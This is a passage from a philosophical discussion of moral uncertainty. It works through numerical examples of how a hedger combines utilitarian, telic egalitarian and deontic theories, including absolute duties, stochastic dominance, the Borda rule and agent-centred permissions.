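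If the wind carried the good to Ruth, nobody has shown favoritism. Leaving it with her scores 10 on both theories, while destroying it scores 0 on utilitarianism and −c on the deontic theory. The hedger leaves it with her at any credence. But if the hedger gave it to Ruth out of favoritism, the deontic theory might hold that the unfairness continues until someone corrects it. Leaving the good with her then scores 10 − w on that theory, and the mixture favors destroying it when

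p(w − c) > 10

The constraint offsets part of the penalty for unequal treatment, which raises the credence needed. With w = 25, the results are:

| Situation | Credence above which nobody ends up with the good |
|---|---|
| The hedger must give it to Ruth or to nobody | 0.4 |
| The hedger can hold a lottery that removes the penalty | None |
| The wind gave it to Ruth | None |
| The hedger gave it to Ruth unfairly, and c = 10 | 0.67 |
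| The hedger gave it to Ruth unfairly, and c is 15 or more | None |

Not every deontic egalitarian would make c large. Parfit doubts that any constraint protects windfalls. Killing one person to save many injures that person and uses their death as a means, but redistributing manna that the wind blew into someone's lap does neither. Marshall, in *Bringing About Equality*, says it is permissible to tax the rich to make society more equal, but observes that someone might still object to conscripting people into particular jobs. So the size of c seems to depend on what we take. But in Parfit's case other people receive what we take, so c could be low there and still be high for destroying something that nobody else can use.

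The penalty must also apply only to the hedger's own acts. Bruns (2021) describes deontic constraints as prohibiting harm to innocent people even to prevent greater harms of the same type. Suppose two strangers will each destroy someone's 10-unit good unless the hedger destroys Ruth's. A theory that subtracted c for every act of destruction, no matter who committed it, would favor destroying Ruth's good, because one such act is better than two. Under a constraint, only the hedger's act is penalized. Destroying Ruth's good saves 10 units overall, so the mixture opposes it only when pc exceeds 10. With c = 30, that requires p above 1/3. Averaging therefore weakens the constraint when utilitarianism favors the harm.

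### O'Brien's nonconsequentialist egalitarianism

One can accept such a constraint and still believe that inequality is bad in itself. David O'Brien, whose argument produced the four conflicting commitments described earlier, recommends this combination. He thinks the conflict makes the usual pluralist reply to the leveling-down objection inadequate, and that egalitarians would do better to place their view within a nonconsequentialist theory. In such a theory, leveling down might produce a better outcome and still be wrong.

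O'Brien's *Research statement* (2021) puts the conclusion more strongly, holding that egalitarianism is acceptable only if it can be part of a nonconsequentialist theory. O'Brien adds that whether there is a plausible basis for combining the two depends on why inequality matters. He proposes that certain inequalities constitute unfairness, and that they are bad because unfairness is bad.

To test O'Brien's remedy in a mixture with utilitarianism, take an egalitarian theory with λ = 3, which ranks outcome B above A by 12 points, and add a penalty c for leveling Ruth down. The egalitarian theory forbids the act if c is above 12. Utilitarianism ranks A above B by 6 points. Both theories then favor leaving A alone, so by theory unanimity the mixture does too, whatever the credences and exchange rate.

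The prohibition on leveling down is less secure when the hedger also has some credence in an ordinary telic theory. Suppose the credences are 0.5 in the nonconsequentialist theory with c = 14, 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in a telic theory with λ = 3 and no constraint. The telic theory contributes 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points in favor of leveling down. The other two contribute 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 points against. The hedger therefore levels Ruth down, despite 70 percent credence in theories that forbid it. Preventing this would require c to be above 16.8. A theory can forbid leveling down without specifying how wrong it is, but in a mixture the degree of wrongness can determine whether the hedger does it.

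The constraint also does not cover harms that the hedger merely allows. Suppose a natural disaster is about to turn A into B, and the hedger could prevent it without sacrificing anything. If the theory forbids only causing the loss, standing by carries no penalty. When the hedger divides credence equally between this theory and utilitarianism, the combined scores are 5 for A and 8 for B, so the hedger lets the disaster happen. If the theory also forbade standing by, the hedger would prevent the disaster but would still have to regard B as the better outcome. A deontic egalitarian who denies that inequality is bad in itself has no such reason to welcome the disaster.

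### Absolute duties

The penalties so far have been finite, so enough welfare can always outweigh them. Some deontologists reject such trade-offs. *Consequentializing Constraints* describes side-constraint theorists as holding that we may not do certain kinds of act for the sake of any end. It also distinguishes infringing a constraint (doing an act of the forbidden kind) from violating it (doing so wrongly). With a finite penalty, someone can infringe a constraint without violating it if enough is at stake. If a duty is absolute, every infringement is a violation, and the obvious way to represent this in a weighted sum is an infinite penalty.

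If w is infinite, giving the good straight to Ruth has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity at any positive p. A hedger with one-in-a-billion credence in the deontic theory would throw the good away, even if it were worth a million units. A lottery avoids this only if it removes the penalty completely. The hedger could replace infinity with a very large number, but then the duty would no longer be absolute.

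Two absolute duties can also conflict. One theory might absolutely forbid leaving Ruth with a good she received through favoritism, while another absolutely forbids taking it from her. If we have some credence in each theory, both options have an expected score of minus infinity, so the formula cannot rank them.

In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that the content of moral theories should determine how we combine them, and applies stochastic dominance to absolutist deontology. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. This comparison uses probabilities and an ordering of levels, so it doesn't require adding infinite numbers.

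For the two conflicting duties, let q be the credence in the theory that forbids leaving the good with Ruth and 1 − q the credence in the theory that forbids taking it away. Leaving it with her is worth 10 if it isn't forbidden, and taking it away is worth 0 if it isn't forbidden. If q is 1/2 or less, leaving it with her is no more likely to be forbidden than taking it away and is the only option that could be worth 10, so it dominates. If q is above 1/2, taking it away is less likely to be forbidden but can never be worth 10, so neither option dominates.

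The same test stops a tiny credence in an absolute duty from controlling the original choice. Giving the good directly to Ruth is forbidden with probability p and otherwise worth 10, while giving it to nobody is worth 0 for certain. Neither option dominates at any p strictly between 0 and 1. But dominance alone does not rule out favoring Ruth even for a hedger who is 99 percent sure that doing so is absolutely forbidden, and that hedger would probably want more guidance.

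### Theories that only rank options or permit them

A hedger can use the Borda rule for deontic theories that only rank options. Suppose the deontic theory ranks the lottery first, giving the good to nobody second and giving it directly to Ruth last. Utilitarianism ranks the lottery and giving it to Ruth joint first, and giving it to nobody last. With credence p in the deontic theory, the weighted totals are 1 + p for the lottery, 2p − 2 for giving the good to nobody and 1 − 3p for giving it directly to Ruth.

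The rule always selects the lottery when it is available. When it isn't, the hedger wastes the good if p is above 1/2, whether the good is worth 10 units or 10,000, because the rule doesn't depend on how much is at stake. This limits the influence of an absolute duty in which the hedger has little credence, but it also lets a fairly probable duty outweigh an enormous benefit.

Expected choiceworthiness also has difficulty accommodating permissions. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its path. Commonsense morality says that you may do this but don't have to. Expected choiceworthiness requires one number for each option. If commonsense morality gives both options the same number, the slightest credence in a more demanding theory makes the sacrifice the only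 appropriate choice. If the numbers differ, the permission still disappears unless the combined scores happen to tie. And if the options are "on a par," meaning comparable but neither better nor worse nor exactly equal, single numbers cannot represent them.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd instead give each option two numbers. Its requiring strength measures how strongly the reasons for it count toward making it obligatory, and its justifying strength measures how strongly they count toward making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. In the trolley case, they give refusing a requiring strength of 1/2 and a justifying strength of 10, and give rescuing 5 for both. Refusing is permissible because 10 is more than 5, and rescuing is permissible because 5 is more than 1/2. They use this distinction in Expected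 Balance of Reasons, a modified version of expected choiceworthiness that allows for permissions under moral uncertainty.

A simple way to apply the distinction to equality is to average the two strengths separately. Suppose Ruth, at 10, considers giving up 6 units out of solidarity with Sam, who would gain nothing. Utilitarianism requires her to keep them with a strength of 6 and offers no justification for giving them up. A deontic theory might require neither choice and give her solidarity a justifying strength of 6. Giving up the units is then permissible if

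6p ≥ 6(1 − p)

which holds when p is at least 1/2. Keeping them is permissible at any credence. If she used ordinary expected choiceworthiness and gave the two options equal scores on the deontic theory, she would have to keep the units unless she was certain of that theory.

This permission might not extend to anyone else. Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate their distinction with Daniel Muñoz's account of rights. On this account, people have the same basic rights against themselves as against others, and they waive these rights by consenting. If Ruth has a right to her advantage, she waives it when she chooses to give up the 6 units, but a hedger who takes them without her consent infringes it.
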